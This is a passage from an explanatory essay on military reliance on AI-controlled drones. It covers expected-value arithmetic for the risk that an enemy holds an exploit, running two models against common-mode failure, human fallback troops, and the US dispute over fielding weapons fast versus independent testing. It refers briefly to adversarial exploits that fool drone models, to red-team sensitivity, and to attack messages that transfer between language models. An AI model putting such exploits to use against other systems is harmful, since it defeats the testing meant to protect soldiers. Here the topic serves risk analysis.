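The confidence an army needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from relying on the drones if they work, L the loss if the enemy defeats them, and p the probability that the enemy has a working exploit and uses it. Relying on them pays on average when

(1 − p) × G is greater than p × L

or, rearranged, when p is less than G ÷ (G + L).

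Suppose an army can hold part of the front with drones alone and send its anti-tank troops elsewhere. If the drones fail, enemy tanks break through, and the loss is four times the gain from freeing the troops. The army should rely on the drones only if p, the chance that they fail, is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If the enemy would certainly use any exploit it had, a clean result from a test with 90 per cent sensitivity would be good enough, because it leaves p at 9 per cent, whereas 30 per cent sensitivity would leave p too high, at 41 per cent. For a minor patrol where the loss would be only a quarter of the gain, the limit is 80 per cent, and the army could rely on the drones even in the espionage case.

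An enemy does best to save a good exploit for a high-stakes battle, so p rises with the importance of the mission. The sum should therefore use the loss in the worst battle the army might fight with these drones, not the average loss in an exercise.

An army's worst battle is much worse if all its drones run the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the army loses about 100 and almost never more than 130. If they all run the same model and the 10 per cent is the chance that the enemy can fool it, the army still loses 100 on average, but it has a one-in-ten chance of losing all 1,000 and otherwise loses none.

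Installing a different model in half the fleet can reduce this danger. If the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding an exploit for each model, and an exploit for one does not work on the other, the chance of losing every drone falls from 10 per cent to 1. But the chance of losing at least half rises from 10 per cent to 19, so using two models helps an army that can hold the front with 500 of its 1,000 drones and hurts one that needs them all.

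The chance of losing everything also depends on how often an exploit for one model works on the other. If it works one time in eight, roughly the rate for the messages that Jain and colleagues replayed on other language models, the chance is about 3 per cent. If it works half the time, the chance is back at 10 per cent, and the army has gained nothing from the second model. Two models trained on the same pictures may well share weaknesses. Maintaining both also means testers must divide their time between them.

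A human fallback reduces the loss instead of the probability. Suppose the army keeps some anti-tank troops close behind the drones. It can send fewer troops elsewhere, so the gain falls from 1 to 0.8, but if the drones fail, the troops stop most of the tanks and the loss falls from 4 to 1. The average result of each choice is:

| Probability of a working exploit | Drones alone | Drones with troops behind them |
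|---|---|---|
| 9% | +0.55 | +0.64 |
| 41% | −1.06 | +0.06 |
| 74% | −2.68 | −0.53 |

If the army has troops to fall back on, relying on the drones is worthwhile whether its red team's sensitivity is closer to 30 or 90 per cent, though only just at 30. Without the troops, it has to know which figure is closer. This is mainly why a fallback is attractive, since nobody can measure sensitivity to unforeseen attacks. But the troops won't bring the loss down to 1 if they haven't trained without drones for two years, or if they wait for a drone to report the tanks before they move.

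### Field now or test first

The US government has recently favoured speed. In his January 2026 AI memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, believes the military has long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The pace has not slowed since. The Pentagon set deadlines for firming up its Autonomous Warfare Command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

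Supporters of fielding weapons sooner have a serious argument. If an attack drone would save ten soldiers a month in a war, 60 more soldiers would die during six more months of testing, and the testing might find nothing. A rival that fields its own drones sooner also learns sooner, because combat exposes them to a real enemy who is trying to defeat them. No test range can fully imitate that, and engineers can fix the problems that combat reveals.

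Learning from use works best in a war that has already begun, when the enemy has strong reason to use the exploits it has. In peacetime, an army could operate its drones for ten years, fix hundreds of ordinary faults and learn nothing about an exploit that the enemy is saving. Fast fielding is therefore easier to justify for Ukraine than for a country preparing for a war that may come in the 2030s.

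Those who want independent testing first point out that a weapon's builders and buyers have reasons to think well of it. CBS News reports that Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because lawmakers thought the Pentagon lacked a clear, independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. A letter from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cites the rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the new strategy for measuring success by how quickly the military adopts technology, not by whether it works reliably.

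Cuts to DOT&E have intensified the dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior officials thought the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but risked the loss of independent oversight. A year later, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's finding that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Without a record of a weapon's weaknesses, commanders cannot plan around them, for example by keeping troops in reserve.

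Outsiders can now check less of this. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website. Some secrecy in testing is justified, since a list of untried attacks would help an enemy. But Congress can read secret reports, and Warren's office points out that the law also requires an unclassified version.

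The Pentagon's responsible AI office is understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports GAO's findings that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible AI efforts were incomplete in April. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On this view, testing that shows operators where a system is weak makes the system more useful in a war.

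Some advocates of caution want limits on use until states have more experience. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices agreed by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts after almost two years of talks. The experts call for independent red teams, testing throughout a system's life, and a search for new hazards before a system moves to a new kind of operation. They also endorse the precautionary principle, which means pausing to review a technology whose effects are unknown or disputed. Chinese participation only partly answers the fear that caution would give China an advantage, because the experts did not speak for their governments.

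The two sides disagree less about method than their statements suggest. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers early, testing in repeated short rounds and getting user feedback throughout, all of which can save time. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The following August, Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of them.

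The reliance sum can help an army judge when speed is reasonable. If it would use the drone even at a 74 per cent chance of an exploit, as on the minor patrol, waiting for a better estimate won't change the decision. It can reasonably field the drone, keep testing, and fix what it finds. If a failure would leave the front open to attack, whether the army should rely on the drone at all depends on whether the chance is 9 or 41 per cent, and a few months of stronger testing could be worth the delay. An army can also field the drone early for patrols and withhold it from the more dangerous role until the evidence improves. But commanders under pressure may ignore that limit once the drones have done well on patrol.

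It also needs someone other than the programme's own managers to estimate the probabilities, and fast programmes are the least likely to have such a person. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026 included 15 of the roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's main fast tracks. Warren's office quotes GAO's concern that the armed services may be using that track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.
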